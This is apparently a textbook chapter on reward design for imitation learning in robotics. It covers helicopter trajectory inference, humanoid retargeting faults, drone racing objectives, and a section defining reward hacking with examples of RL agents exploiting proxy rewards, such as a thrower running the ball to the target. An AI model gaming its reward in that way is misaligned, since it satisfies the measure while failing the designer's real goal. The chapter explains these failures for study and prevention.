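A reference trajectory can be wrong because the expert made a mistake, because the recording is inaccurate, or because the learner's body can't do what the expert's did. A tracking reward doesn't distinguish between these faults, since it depends only on the agent's distance from the target.

Suppose a helicopter pilot means to flip on the spot but drifts three metres east. If the reward is for tracking the demonstration, a learner earns the most by copying the drift and loses reward if it flips on the spot as the pilot intended.

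A recording error can also distort behaviour indirectly. If motion capture places a walking person 10 cm below the floor, a robot can't sink through the floor, but it can bend its knees to bring its head, trunk and arms closer to their targets. If the reward puts enough weight on positions, the robot learns to walk in a crouch. A mismatch between the demonstrator's body and the robot's has similar effects. A robot 1.3 metres tall that is given an adult's footprints as targets has to lunge at every step or fall behind, and it learns whichever loses less reward.

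If the recording is inaccurate or the learner's body differs from the expert's, there is usually some tracking error that more training doesn't remove. An expert's mistake is harder to notice, because the learner may copy it with no tracking error.

### Estimating what a pilot meant to fly

*Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) describes a way to remove many of an expert's mistakes, using aerobatics flown by an expert pilot with a radio-controlled helicopter. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the full system. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept roughly the best five flights. Every flight had mistakes, but they differed from one flight to the next. The method treats the flights as noisy copies of a single intended trajectory that nobody flew.

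The flights differ in timing, so averaging them moment by moment, though simpler, can distort the maneuver. In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The average of two recordings swings only 71% as far as either one if they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and not at all if they are half a cycle apart.

Even when demonstrations are perfectly aligned in time, their average may be physically impossible. Suppose a helicopter tilts 60° left in one flight and 60° right in another, with the same thrust. The rotor pushes along its own axis, so only half the thrust pushes upwards in each flight. The averaged record shows a level helicopter with full thrust but only half the lift it should have.

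The researchers instead wrote down how an intended trajectory could have produced the recordings:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + \beta_t + \text{noise}$$

$$y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + \delta^k_j + \text{noise}$$

Here $z_t$ is the intended state and controls at step $t$. The function $f$ is a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls, fitted to 20 minutes of flight data, so the first equation keeps the intended trajectory close to one the helicopter can fly. The model is crude, and in some manoeuvres its prediction of vertical acceleration was wrong by up to three times the acceleration due to gravity. The term $\beta_t$ changes slowly and corrects for errors that are consistent across the flights.

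In the second equation, $y^k_j$ is frame $j$ of flight $k$. It equals the intended state at some step $\tau^k_j$, plus a drift $\delta^k_j$ and random noise.

The drift term is necessary because a pilot who strays from the intended position stays off it for a while. If the helicopter is three metres too far east for ten seconds, a model with only independent noise would treat every frame as separate evidence that the pilot meant to be there. The drift term lets each flight's position move slowly away from the intended one. It applies only to position, so it can't account for a wrong tilt or speed.

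The index $\tau^k_j$ accounts for differences in timing. The intended trajectory has twice as many steps as the average flight, and each new frame of a flight advances one, two or three steps along it. The normal pace is therefore two steps per frame, and a flight can locally run at between half and one and a half times that pace. If the flights average 1,000 frames, the intended trajectory has 2,000 steps, and a quick flight of 900 frames advances about 2.2 steps per frame. With only 1,000 steps, the normal pace would be one step per frame, and a flight could go slightly faster only by skipping whole steps.

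The researchers also added the pilot's knowledge of the manoeuvres. A good flip, roll or tic-toc stays in one place, and a good loop stays in a vertical plane. The method treats each piece of advice as another noisy measurement of the intended trajectory. Nobody can flip a helicopter perfectly on the spot, so the noise level should let the advice pull the estimate towards a fixed position without forcing it there.

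### Alternating between the path and the timing

If the program knew the timing of each flight, it could estimate the intended trajectory with standard methods, and if it knew the trajectory, it could work out the timing. It knows neither, so it alternates:

1. Spread each flight's frames evenly along the intended trajectory as a first guess.
2. Keep the timing fixed and estimate the trajectory with a *Kalman smoother*. This predicts each state from the one before, then moves the prediction towards the recorded frames, trusting the less noisy sources more. It works forwards and then backwards, so later frames also improve earlier estimates.
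3. Re-estimate the noise in the model, the recordings and the advice.
4. Keep the trajectory fixed and realign each flight with it by dynamic time warping, which other researchers use as a reward.
5. Re-estimate how often each flight advances by one, two or three steps, then return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

The realignment uses only the most likely trajectory, so the researchers can't guarantee that every round improves the fit, but they report that it worked very well in practice.

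The program uses the whole range of plausible trajectories when it estimates the noise levels. If it chose a single trajectory and the noise levels together, it could get an infinitely good score by following the crude model exactly and setting the model's noise to zero, even if the result looked little like the flights.

The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although nobody had specified that loops should be round. But the method can only remove mistakes that vary between flights. If the pilot enters every loop too slowly, the slow entry becomes part of the inferred trajectory unless the advice contradicts it.

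### What happened in the air

The helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt with the inferred target. The researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to write a tic-toc trajectory by hand. In rolls on the spot, the helicopter's position had a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres in earlier work with a handwritten target. The new system also used more accurate models for each part of the manoeuvre, so the improvement was not due to the better target alone.

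The helicopter also flew a full airshow of manoeuvres in quick succession. Its root-mean-square position error was 3.29 metres on the first flight and 1.75 metres after the researchers used data from its own flights to improve the model. The pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

The controller minimised squared tracking errors, much as Atkeson and Schaal's pendulum planner did. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well, which had often not been true with handwritten targets. They think this is because the helicopter could very nearly fly the inferred trajectory.

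If the agent can match the target exactly, every error can be zero at once, so the same behaviour is best whatever the weights. If the target is impossible, the weights determine which part of it the agent gives up. Suppose a target position and a target tilt conflict, so that the two errors, in suitable units, must add up to at least 1. With equal weights on the squared errors, the best compromise is an error of 0.5 for each. If position has nine times the weight, the best compromise is a position error of 0.1 and a tilt error of 0.9. If a designer keeps having to adjust the weights, there may therefore be a problem with the target.

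### A good landing that the helicopter shouldn't copy

Sometimes the learner should not copy a demonstration exactly, even when the expert performs well. When a helicopter's engine fails, a skilled pilot can glide down with the rotor spinning freely, pull up near the ground to lose speed, and use the rotor's remaining energy to land. Abbeel and colleagues recorded their pilot doing this, then slowed down his best pull-up and used that as a target.

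The pilot could judge height more accurately than the computer, so he came in fast and timed the pull-up to turn forward speed into rotor speed. The computer could measure rotor speed more accurately, so it could keep the rotor at the right speed throughout the descent. It needed less forward speed in reserve, which made a slower approach safer. The helicopter landed this way 25 times without damage. The recordings alone couldn't have led to the slower approach, because it depended on a difference in what the pilot and the computer could sense.

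### Fitting a human motion to a robot

The pilot and the computer flew the same kind of helicopter, but a humanoid robot usually learns from a person whose limbs, joints and weight differ from its own. Designers therefore first convert the person's motion into targets for the robot's body, a step called *retargeting*. A typical program pairs human body parts with robot parts, scales the human positions to the robot's size, and searches for joint angles that put the robot's parts in those positions. The program relies mostly on geometry and doesn't check whether the robot could balance or produce the necessary forces.

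Scaling can make a planted foot slide. Suppose a program scales the trunk's travel by $s_r$ and the foot's position relative to the trunk by $s_f$. For a trunk at position $p_r$ and a foot at $p_f$, the foot's target is

$$s_f(p_f - p_r) + s_r\,p_r = s_f\,p_f + (s_r - s_f)\,p_r$$

While the person's foot stays still, $p_f$ is constant but $p_r$ keeps moving. If the factors are 0.8 for the trunk and 0.7 for the foot, and the trunk moves 60 cm during the step, the target foot slides 6 cm along the floor. The robot then earns more reward for sliding its foot than for keeping it still.

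Height errors make the body float or sink into the floor. Different proportions can make an arm pass through the chest or one leg through the other. Joint angles can also jump when the search gets stuck on a poor solution, for example after an arm rotates too far and reaches its limit.

Some corrections create new faults. The widely used program PHC shifts a whole clip up or down so that its lowest point touches the floor. If a foot is far too low in one frame, the rest of the clip ends up in the air. In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) found that this left the robot floating by 30 cm or more in some clips, and they replaced the correction with one based on the average height.

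### How much do these faults matter?

Araújo and colleagues took 21 motions, lasting from 5 seconds to about 2 minutes, and retargeted each to the Unitree G1 humanoid with the open programs PHC and ProtoMotions and with their own program, GMR. They also used versions supplied by Unitree, whose retargeting method is not public. They then trained a separate policy on each version with BeyondMimic, leaving its reward unchanged because they suspected that enough reward tuning can hide most retargeting faults.

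They tested every policy 100 times in the training simulator, 4,096 times with randomly varied simulator settings, and 100 times in a second simulator running the real robot's control software. On 14 of the motions, all four versions succeeded almost every time. The table shows some of the exceptions, with results from the 4,096 trials with varied settings.

| Motion | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree |
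|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 2 | 53.5% | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 1 | 0% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| Dance 2 | 0.02% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| Dance 5 | 100% | 99.98% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Run, stop and go | 20.5% | 40.3% | 91.2% | 99.8% |

The researchers looked for faults in the versions that did badly. In PHC's Dance 1 and Dance 2, the body sank into the floor, by 60 cm in one case. The legs passed through each other in the ProtoMotions run, and the waist jumped in GMR's Dance 5, which succeeded only 51% of the time in the second simulator. PHC's version of another two-minute dance worked, so length was not the problem for PHC.

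The zeros depend partly on how success was defined. A trial counted as a success only if the robot's height and orientation stayed close enough to the reference, so a robot that danced perfectly on the floor could fail because the reference was below the floor. The starting pose also affected some results. In the second simulator, policies for one turning motion succeeded between 14% and 100% of the time when the reference started at its first frame, and at least 99% when it started 49 frames later. Araújo and colleagues didn't repair individual faults and retrain, so the link between each fault and its failure is plausible but untested.

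A retargeting program could also get high success rates by making a motion easier. To check for this, the researchers asked 20 people which of two retargeted clips looked more like the original. People preferred GMR to both PHC and ProtoMotions, and preferred Unitree's version to GMR, though they found those two harder to tell apart. In this study, the versions that were easiest to track also looked most like the originals. The study covered one robot and one motion collection and excluded motions that involve objects.

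### Making the reference possible before tracking it

In OmniTrack, Li and colleagues use a simulated robot to repair the reference. They argue that a real robot can't do this while it moves, because it lacks exact measurements of its position and velocity and so can't detect when a target is impossible. Instead, it keeps acting to reduce the error and falls.

OmniTrack first trains a policy with full information about the simulation to track the raw reference as closely as physics and the robot's motor limits allow. Training episodes end only after large errors, so the policy can depart from impossible targets. OmniTrack then records the simulated robot's actual motion and uses it as the new reference. A second policy learns to track this reference using only the information available on a real robot.

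Repairing two motion collections reduced the share of time that a body part was inside the floor or another body part from 20.3% and 67.7% to zero. Floating also fell to zero, though Li and colleagues counted it only when the robot's base stayed above 0.8 metres for more than a second. The repaired joint positions differed from the originals by an average of 21 mm and 16 mm. We can't tell from those averages how much of the change was repair and how much was loss of intended movement.

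The next experiment gives better evidence. Li and colleagues trained policies on raw and repaired versions of the same clips, then measured both sets of policies against the raw clips while pushing the robot at random.

| Training clips | Success, raw | Success, repaired | Error, raw | Error, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 98.1% | 41 mm | 38 mm |
| 20 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 48 mm | 43 mm |
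| 40 | 88.2% | 92.6% | 51 mm | 45 mm |

The policies with repaired references stayed closer to the original motions than the policies that tracked the originals directly, so on average the repairs reduced accuracy less than the impossible targets did. The benefit was largest for difficult movements. On 24 hard clips, the full system succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the best alternative trained on raw references. On unseen motions, the difference was only about 0.3 percentage points.

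### What does the repair assume?

A repaired reference is easier to follow, but every repair involves a guess about what the expert meant. *Make Tracking Easy* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discards a clip as "floating" if the lowest point of the feet is, on average, more than 10 cm above the floor. Its examples of floating clips include sitting and lying poses. A person sitting on a chair appears to float if the recording left out the chair. Deleting the clip makes sense for a robot that will never encounter a chair, but it also means the robot can't learn to sit from that clip.

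A physically possible motion can still preserve a retargeting program's mistakes. In *SMR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one set of simulated robots to track GMR's output and another to track points on the human body, scaled to the robot. Robots in both sets almost never collided with themselves. The first set was 8.2 cm from the human points on average, no better than GMR itself at 7.7 cm, while the second was 2.8 cm away. This measure favours the second set, which was trained on those points.

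Gu and colleagues then used the better recordings to train a new retargeting program. With the same robot controller, the new program's output led to success on 97% of 400 test motions, compared with 90% for GMR's. But only 89,686 of the 145,933 simulated performances passed the researchers' checks for accuracy and physical limits. If the rejected 39% were mostly unusual or difficult movements, the training data would underrepresent them.

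*ReActor* (Müller, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reference and trains the tracking policy at the same time. If the program could change the reference freely, it could remove all tracking error by turning every motion into standing still, so it is allowed only limited offsets between paired body parts and a limited change in each clip's height. Policies later trained on the adjusted references completed 97.5% of motions on the G1, compared with 89.9% for GMR and 95.5% for OmniRetarget, which forces the feet to the ground whenever it estimates that the person's feet were there.

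ReActor also lets the simulated robot push on its own body with an artificial force, because some motions, such as a handstand by a robot without hands, would otherwise be infeasible. A penalty discourages the robot from using this force. Lowering the penalty makes the motions less realistic, but raising it makes more of the difficult ones fail. In one example, when Müller and colleagues retargeted human motion to a four-legged robot, the robot stopped following the person because stopping reduced its use of the force. A recording of that attempt could be physically plausible and easy to track, but it would no longer show what the person did.

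## Can an agent track well and still fail at the task?

An agent may closely track a flawless recording, with a body that can reproduce it, and still not do what the designer wants. Peng and colleagues tested this with two of DeepMimic's motions. In one task, the character had to hit a target with its foot, using a recorded spinning kick. The target appeared 0.6 to 0.8 metres away, at a different height and in a different direction each time. In the other, the character had to hit a target 2.5 to 3.5 metres away with a ball, using a recorded baseball pitch.

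The researchers trained one policy on the tracking reward alone, one on a task reward alone, and one on a weighted sum with 70% of the weight on tracking. The task reward was $\exp(-4d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from the foot or ball to the target, and the reward rose to 1 after a hit. They ran 100 trials of each policy.

| Reward during training | Kick hits target | Ball hits target |
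|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | 19% | 5% |
| Task only | 55% | 93% |
| Both | 99% | 75% |

The recorded kick goes in one direction, and the tracking reward doesn't depend on where the target is. A character that turns to aim therefore loses tracking reward and gains nothing. The 19% of kicks that hit probably landed because the target happened to be in the foot's path. More training on the same reward would only make the character match the recording more closely.

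The task reward had the opposite gap. The character trained on it alone hit the target with the ball 93% of the time, but did so by running to the target with the ball in its hand. This is the best policy in the table if the designer only wants the ball to reach the target. But if the designer wants a throw, the task reward is misspecified, and so is the success rate, which counted the run as a hit. Both left out what a throw looks like, which the recording supplied.

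The recording also raised the kick's success rate from 55% to 99%, probably because trial and error alone seldom finds a good way to get a foot to a target at chest height. The task reward lets the character depart from the recording when doing so increases the total reward. A hit adds at most 0.3 to the reward per step, so aiming is worthwhile if it lowers the average tracking score over the same steps by less than about 0.43. In another of DeepMimic's tasks, a character given only a recording of a straight walk learned to turn and follow a winding beam.

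### Racing a drone with and without a reference

In drone racing, the task reward can do better with no reference trajectory at all. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three ways of flying a small drone through a series of gates as fast as possible:

- **Trajectory tracking.** A planner spends hours computing the fastest possible flight, and a controller then follows it moment by moment.
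- **Contouring control.** A controller stays near a planned path but chooses its own timing.
- **Gate progress.** A policy learns by reinforcement learning from a reward for getting closer to the next gate, with no planned path.

The gate-progress reward at step $k$ is

$$r_k = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - 0.01\,\|\omega_k\|$$

Here $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position, and $\omega_k$ is how fast it is rotating. The reward is −10 for a collision and +10 for finishing the race. Flying in circles brings no net reward, because the drone loses as much moving away from the gate as it gains moving back. A slow approach to a gate collects as much total progress reward as a fast one, so only discounting gives the drone an incentive to hurry.

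The researchers tested each of the three methods from 50 starting positions in two simulators, and then on a real drone. The nominal simulator used the simple physics they had prepared the methods for, with some random variation. The realistic simulator modelled the propellers in more detail.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
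| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Tracking gave the fastest laps when the physics matched the plan, but it failed completely when the physics differed. Because this comparison changed both the algorithm and the objective, Song and colleagues also used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train a policy to track the planned trajectory. That policy passed every gate in the nominal simulator but failed in the realistic one, where a policy trained on gate progress still passed them all. Reinforcement learning also tracked the trajectory slightly less accurately than the conventional controller. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning had an advantage here because it used a better objective, not because it was better at optimisation.

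*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent support for this. A classical drone controller and a learned one tracked about equally well overall when both had the same objective, practice data and view of the upcoming trajectory.

Song and colleagues explain that the fastest possible flight uses all the motors' power, so a drone that falls slightly behind has none left to catch up. Because the target keeps moving, the controller may then cut a corner and hit a gate. The tracking objective penalizes distance from the target equally in open air and next to a gate. The policy trained on gate progress learned to predict less reward near a gate's edge, and it kept further away.

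A less demanding reference can avoid the crashes. Earlier researchers kept some of the drone's thrust in reserve when they planned the flight. Their drone tracked the plan successfully every time, but its laps took 6.12 seconds.

These references came from a planner, so the experiment doesn't directly test a reward made from an expert's flight. A human pilot's lap would probably stay further from the drone's limits, but tracking it would also limit what the drone could gain by flying differently. On another track, a policy trained on gate progress beat three professional pilots, including a former world champion, by taking a shorter route that passed closer to the gates. A reward for tracking the champion's lap would have penalized that route. The policy also had more precise position measurements and faster reactions than the pilots.

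### Does the reference have to go?

Later work suggests that loosening the reference can be enough. In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) kept a planned path but let the drone move freely inside an imaginary tunnel around it that narrowed at each gate. They tuned the controller's weights in simulation using lap times. On a real drone, the controller averaged 5.38 seconds a lap without crashing, about as fast as Song and colleagues' policy and more reliable. The path still guided the drone, but the task determined how closely the drone had to follow it. The new controller also had a better model of the drone's aerodynamics, though a version without that model averaged 5.41 seconds and didn't crash either.

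*Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (Zhao, Guan and Li, 2025) optimised each of the three objectives with the same planning method. Over three laps in simulation, gate progress was slower than contouring control on two tracks (7.47 seconds against 7.14, and 11.16 against 10.26) and faster on the third (17.16 against 17.43). On a real drone, gate progress took 6.56 seconds, while contouring control took 7.13 seconds with the same planning method and 5.84 with a conventional one.

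Two differences may explain why gate progress had no clear advantage here. The planner planned only 0.6 seconds ahead, while a trained policy can learn how its approach to one gate affects the next. The simulated drone also behaved exactly as the planner predicted, so the simulations couldn't show the robustness that Song and colleagues found.

Designers now choose between these rewards to suit the task. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) uses a tracking reward for flying a circle at a set speed and a progress reward for racing through gates. *Race to Recovery* (2026) rewards a simulated racing car for progress along the track without prescribing a racing line, and the car learns to drift on its own. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) instead adds rewards for following a racing line to guide learning.

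### Do people agree with the tracking error?

Dancing has no measure of success like a race's lap time, so designers often judge the result by the tracking error itself. In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well tracking error agrees with human judgement. They ran four humanoid tracking systems in simulation and made 6,000 pairs of clips, each pair showing two systems following the same piece of motion for up to five seconds. Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics chose the better clip, looking first for falls and loss of balance, then for jitter, sliding feet and unnatural movement.

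The table shows how often each measure favoured the clip that the person preferred. It includes only pairs that were kept out of training and for which the person had a clear preference. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Joint-angle error | 80.5% |
| Joint-velocity error | 84.0% |
| Body-position error | 84.1% |
| Accuracy of foot contacts | 78.8% |
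| HumanScore | 90.8% |

Liu and colleagues trained a network called HumanScore on these judgements. It takes in up to five seconds of motion at once, including contact forces, so it can detect a foot that slides or a robot that slowly loses its balance, both of which an average of joint errors can easily hide.

Joint-angle error and HumanScore can rank two systems differently. On motions involving interaction with objects or surroundings, TWIST2 had a lower joint-angle error than SONIC (0.111 radians against 0.128), but its HumanScore was 28.3 out of 100 against SONIC's 54.6. TWIST2 also failed more often, and the error is measured only up to the point of failure.

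Joint-angle error therefore disagreed with the human judgement on one pair in five. Some of those disagreements may be noise, because only one person judged each pair and it is unknown how often a second would have agreed. HumanScore also had an advantage because it learned from the same six people and four systems. Liu and colleagues use it only for evaluation and warn that an agent trained to maximise it could exploit its mistakes.

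### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of a reward that could lead an agent astray. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true objective, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ its expected return under the reward that the designer actually uses, called the *proxy*. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

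$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Suppose one character copies the recorded pitch exactly and misses the target, while another turns slightly to aim and hits it. The first earns an average tracking reward of 1 and the second earns 0.9. If the true objective gives 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the two policies satisfy the definition, because switching from the second to the first raises the tracking reward but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.

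Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, only two kinds of proxy are safe. One ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, and the other gives every policy the same return. To see why, suppose the tracking reward and the true objective agree on the order of three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Tracking return | True return |
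|---|---|---|
| Accurate throw | 1 | 1 |
| Near miss | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fall | 0 | 0 |

A policy that throws accurately half the time and falls the other half has an expected return of 0.5 under both the tracking reward and the true objective. The tracking reward ranks the near miss above this policy, while the true objective ranks the near miss below it. To rank policies the same way, the two rewards must agree on how much better one behaviour is than another, as well as on the order of the three behaviours.

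With a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxies always exist. But the probabilities in a real policy network can vary continuously, so in practice a designer should assume that a tracking reward is hackable. Nearly any other reward is hackable too, which makes the definition a poor way to choose between rewards, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict".

### How far should training go?

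Whether reward hacking occurs depends partly on how hard the agent optimises. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Pan and colleagues (2022) built flawed rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases, better optimisation at first raised both the proxy and the true reward, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who saw only the early results would have had good reason to trust the proxy.

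One response is to stop training before the collapse, and Karwowski and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule for doing so based on a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ. But a designer who knew that limit precisely would already know a lot about the true reward.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues compare the trained policy with a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues', since one wrongly ranked pair of policies is no longer enough to make a proxy hackable.

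The newer definition separates hacking from a reward that merely leaves something out. DeepMimic's imitation-only thrower hit the target in 5% of trials. If the base policy is an untrained character that never hits the target, the thrower failed at the task without hacking the reward, because training made it slightly better. But if the base policy can already aim, further training on the tracking reward alone could make its aim worse, which would count as hacking.

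The definition also suggests keeping the agent close to the base policy, where the proxy is known to be informative. Some tracking systems similarly keep the agent close to the demonstration by ending an episode when the agent strays too far from its target.

### Is a tracking reward harder to exploit?

A defender of tracking could reply that these warnings mainly concern rewards with no upper limit. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of following the course, and could keep adding to its score indefinitely. A tracking reward has a fixed maximum, which the agent reaches by doing what the expert did. If the expert did the task well, an agent that gets the maximum reward does too.

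An agent that maximizes the tracking reward should succeed at the task if it can match a successful demonstration and the task hasn't changed since the recording. The throwing task fails the second condition because the target moves. The reward must also measure everything that matters for success, since maximizing it guarantees a match only in the quantities it compares.

When the agent can't reach the maximum reward, we can infer little from the argument about what it will do instead. Suppose an expert jumps across a gap that is slightly too wide for the robot, in a recording that lasts 60 control steps. If the robot jumps anyway, it earns 0.9 per step for 40 steps, then falls in and ends the episode with a total of 36. If it stops safely at the edge, it earns 0.9 per step for 30 steps and 0.2 per step for the other 30 as the target moves away, a total of 33. Falling into the gap therefore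 earns more than stopping safely, even though a successful jump would have earned 60. DeepMimic's characters that mimed their motions while lying on the floor also earned far less than the maximum.

An agent whose reward is very close to the maximum can also fail if small errors matter to the task. DeepMimic's reward barely changes when a hand is 5 cm out of place, and smaller errors reduce it even less. Suppose a robot has to push a peg into a hole with 2 mm to spare. One policy matches the recording exactly except that the hand is 5 mm to one side, so the peg hits the rim. Under DeepMimic's formula, this policy loses about 0.00015 of the maximum reward of 1. Another policy gets the peg in, but two of its joints are each 0.1 radians from their recorded angles, so it loses about 0.025, roughly 170 times as much as the policy that failed.

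Further training might correct the 5 mm error, since a perfect match would earn 0.00015 more reward, but that is a very weak signal. A separate reward for getting the peg into the hole would give the agent a much stronger one.

### Checking a reward

A designer can detect some of these problems before training by writing down or recording a few bad trajectories and comparing their total rewards with that of an imperfect but successful one. For a throwing task, the bad trajectories might include standing still, falling early, matching the demonstrated pitch perfectly but missing the target, and running to the target with the ball. The totals should account for discounting and the rule for ending episodes, because the jump into the gap has a reward advantage only over the whole episode. If a bad trajectory scores higher than the successful one, the reward needs changing.

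Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, turn this kind of comparison into a number. An expert looks at pairs of trajectories and picks the better one in each, and the program checks which one the reward favours. If $P$ is the number of pairs on which they agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree, then without ties the coefficient is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

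The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. With 12 agreements and 3 disagreements, it is 0.6. Since only the order within each pair counts, a reward that gives a lucky near miss almost as much as a hit can still have a coefficient of 1.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Everyone saw 15 pairs of clips, the expert's choice in each pair, and the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the rewards came from the group that saw the coefficient, and in 20% when they came from the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but with five or six people in each group its size is very uncertain.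 Even with the coefficient, practitioners needed more than 40 adjustments on average.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2023) recommends testing a driving reward by comparing whole trajectories. The reward should rank a safe arrival above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash. A designer can check this without training a car. The same test is useful for a tracking reward, with the demonstration taking the place of the safe arrival.

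These comparisons cover only the behaviour that someone thought to include, and the designer of a throwing task might not think of a character that runs to the target. As with the pendulum, measuring task success separately can catch some of these failures, especially if the tracking reward keeps rising while success falls. But the success measure needs checking too, since the running character scored 93%. The designer therefore still has to watch the trained agent, and can add any new failure to the list of bad trajectories before training again.

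## How does inferring a reward differ from tracking a trajectory?

A tracking reward depends on time as well as the agent's state. Methods that infer a reward usually look for a function of the state, and sometimes the action, that is high in the states the expert seems to have been trying to reach. The difference matters most when the agent can no longer follow the expert's path.

Suppose a person walks 10 metres down a corridor to a door, at 1 metre per second. Someone later puts a box across the corridor at the 5-metre mark. A parallel corridor 3 metres away also leads to the door, but the detour begins at the start and takes 16 seconds. An agent that moves at the person's speed practises with the box in place.

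Under a tracking reward, whether this agent reaches the door depends on where the designer cut the recording. Each second, the agent earns $\exp(-e^2)$, where $e$ is its distance in metres from where the person was at that moment. Over the 10-second recording, walking up to the box and stopping earns about 5.4 and the detour earns about 0.1, so the agent stops at the box. If the recording continues with 20 seconds of the person standing at the door, the detour earns about 15.5 and stopping at the box still earns about 5.4, so the agent takes the detour.

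An agent with an inferred reward of 1 for every second at the door and 0 elsewhere takes the detour in both cases, if it has time to arrive. But the inference can be wrong. If the person was a guard inspecting the corridor, this agent skips the inspection, while the tracker at least covers the first half. The person might also have avoided the parallel corridor even if it had been shorter, perhaps because people sleep there. The demonstration contains no evidence about that, since the direct route was quicker anyway.

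### Matching feature averages

Abbeel and Ng write the weighted sum of features that they assume the expert was trying to maximise as

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 describing the state, such as whether the agent is at the door or touching a wall, and $w$ is the list of unknown weights. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

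$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

These *feature expectations* measure how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with later steps counting for less. The demonstrations give an estimate $\mu_E$ for the expert. If the agent's feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, the agent's and expert's returns also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The agent can therefore do about as well as the expert even if the weights remain unknown.

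The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy on those weights, measure its feature expectations and return to step 2.

The result is a collection of policies. The designer can inspect them and choose one, or the agent can pick one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the average close to the expert's. The final weights are not a reliable estimate of the expert's reward, because they are chosen only to separate the expert from the policies found so far.

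Randomly mixing policies can match the expert's average feature values without reproducing the expert's behaviour. If speed is the only feature and the expert drives at 60 km/h, an agent that drives at 40 on half its trips and at 80 on the rest matches that average exactly. It performs as well as the expert if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If the expert cared about keeping to a steady 60, the list lacks a feature, and the guarantee of equal performance weakens by an amount that depends on how much of the true reward the features can't express.

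### Setting a helicopter's weights

In 2006, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used this algorithm in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* to look for reward weights for a real helicopter. Their reward had 24 features, including squared errors in position, orientation and speed, the squared control inputs, and the squared changes in those inputs. It was still a tracking reward, and they used inverse reinforcement learning only for the weights.

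The researchers recorded a pilot's flight and ran the algorithm, but the weights it produced along the way often led to controllers that were unsafe to fly. They don't explain why, but the algorithm does nothing to prevent this, because its guarantee covers the final collection of policies and not each policy along the way. In one version, the first set of weights is $\mu_E$ minus the starting policy's feature expectations. If the starting controller holds its position better than the pilot did, this gives squared position error a positive weight, and the next controller is rewarded for drifting.

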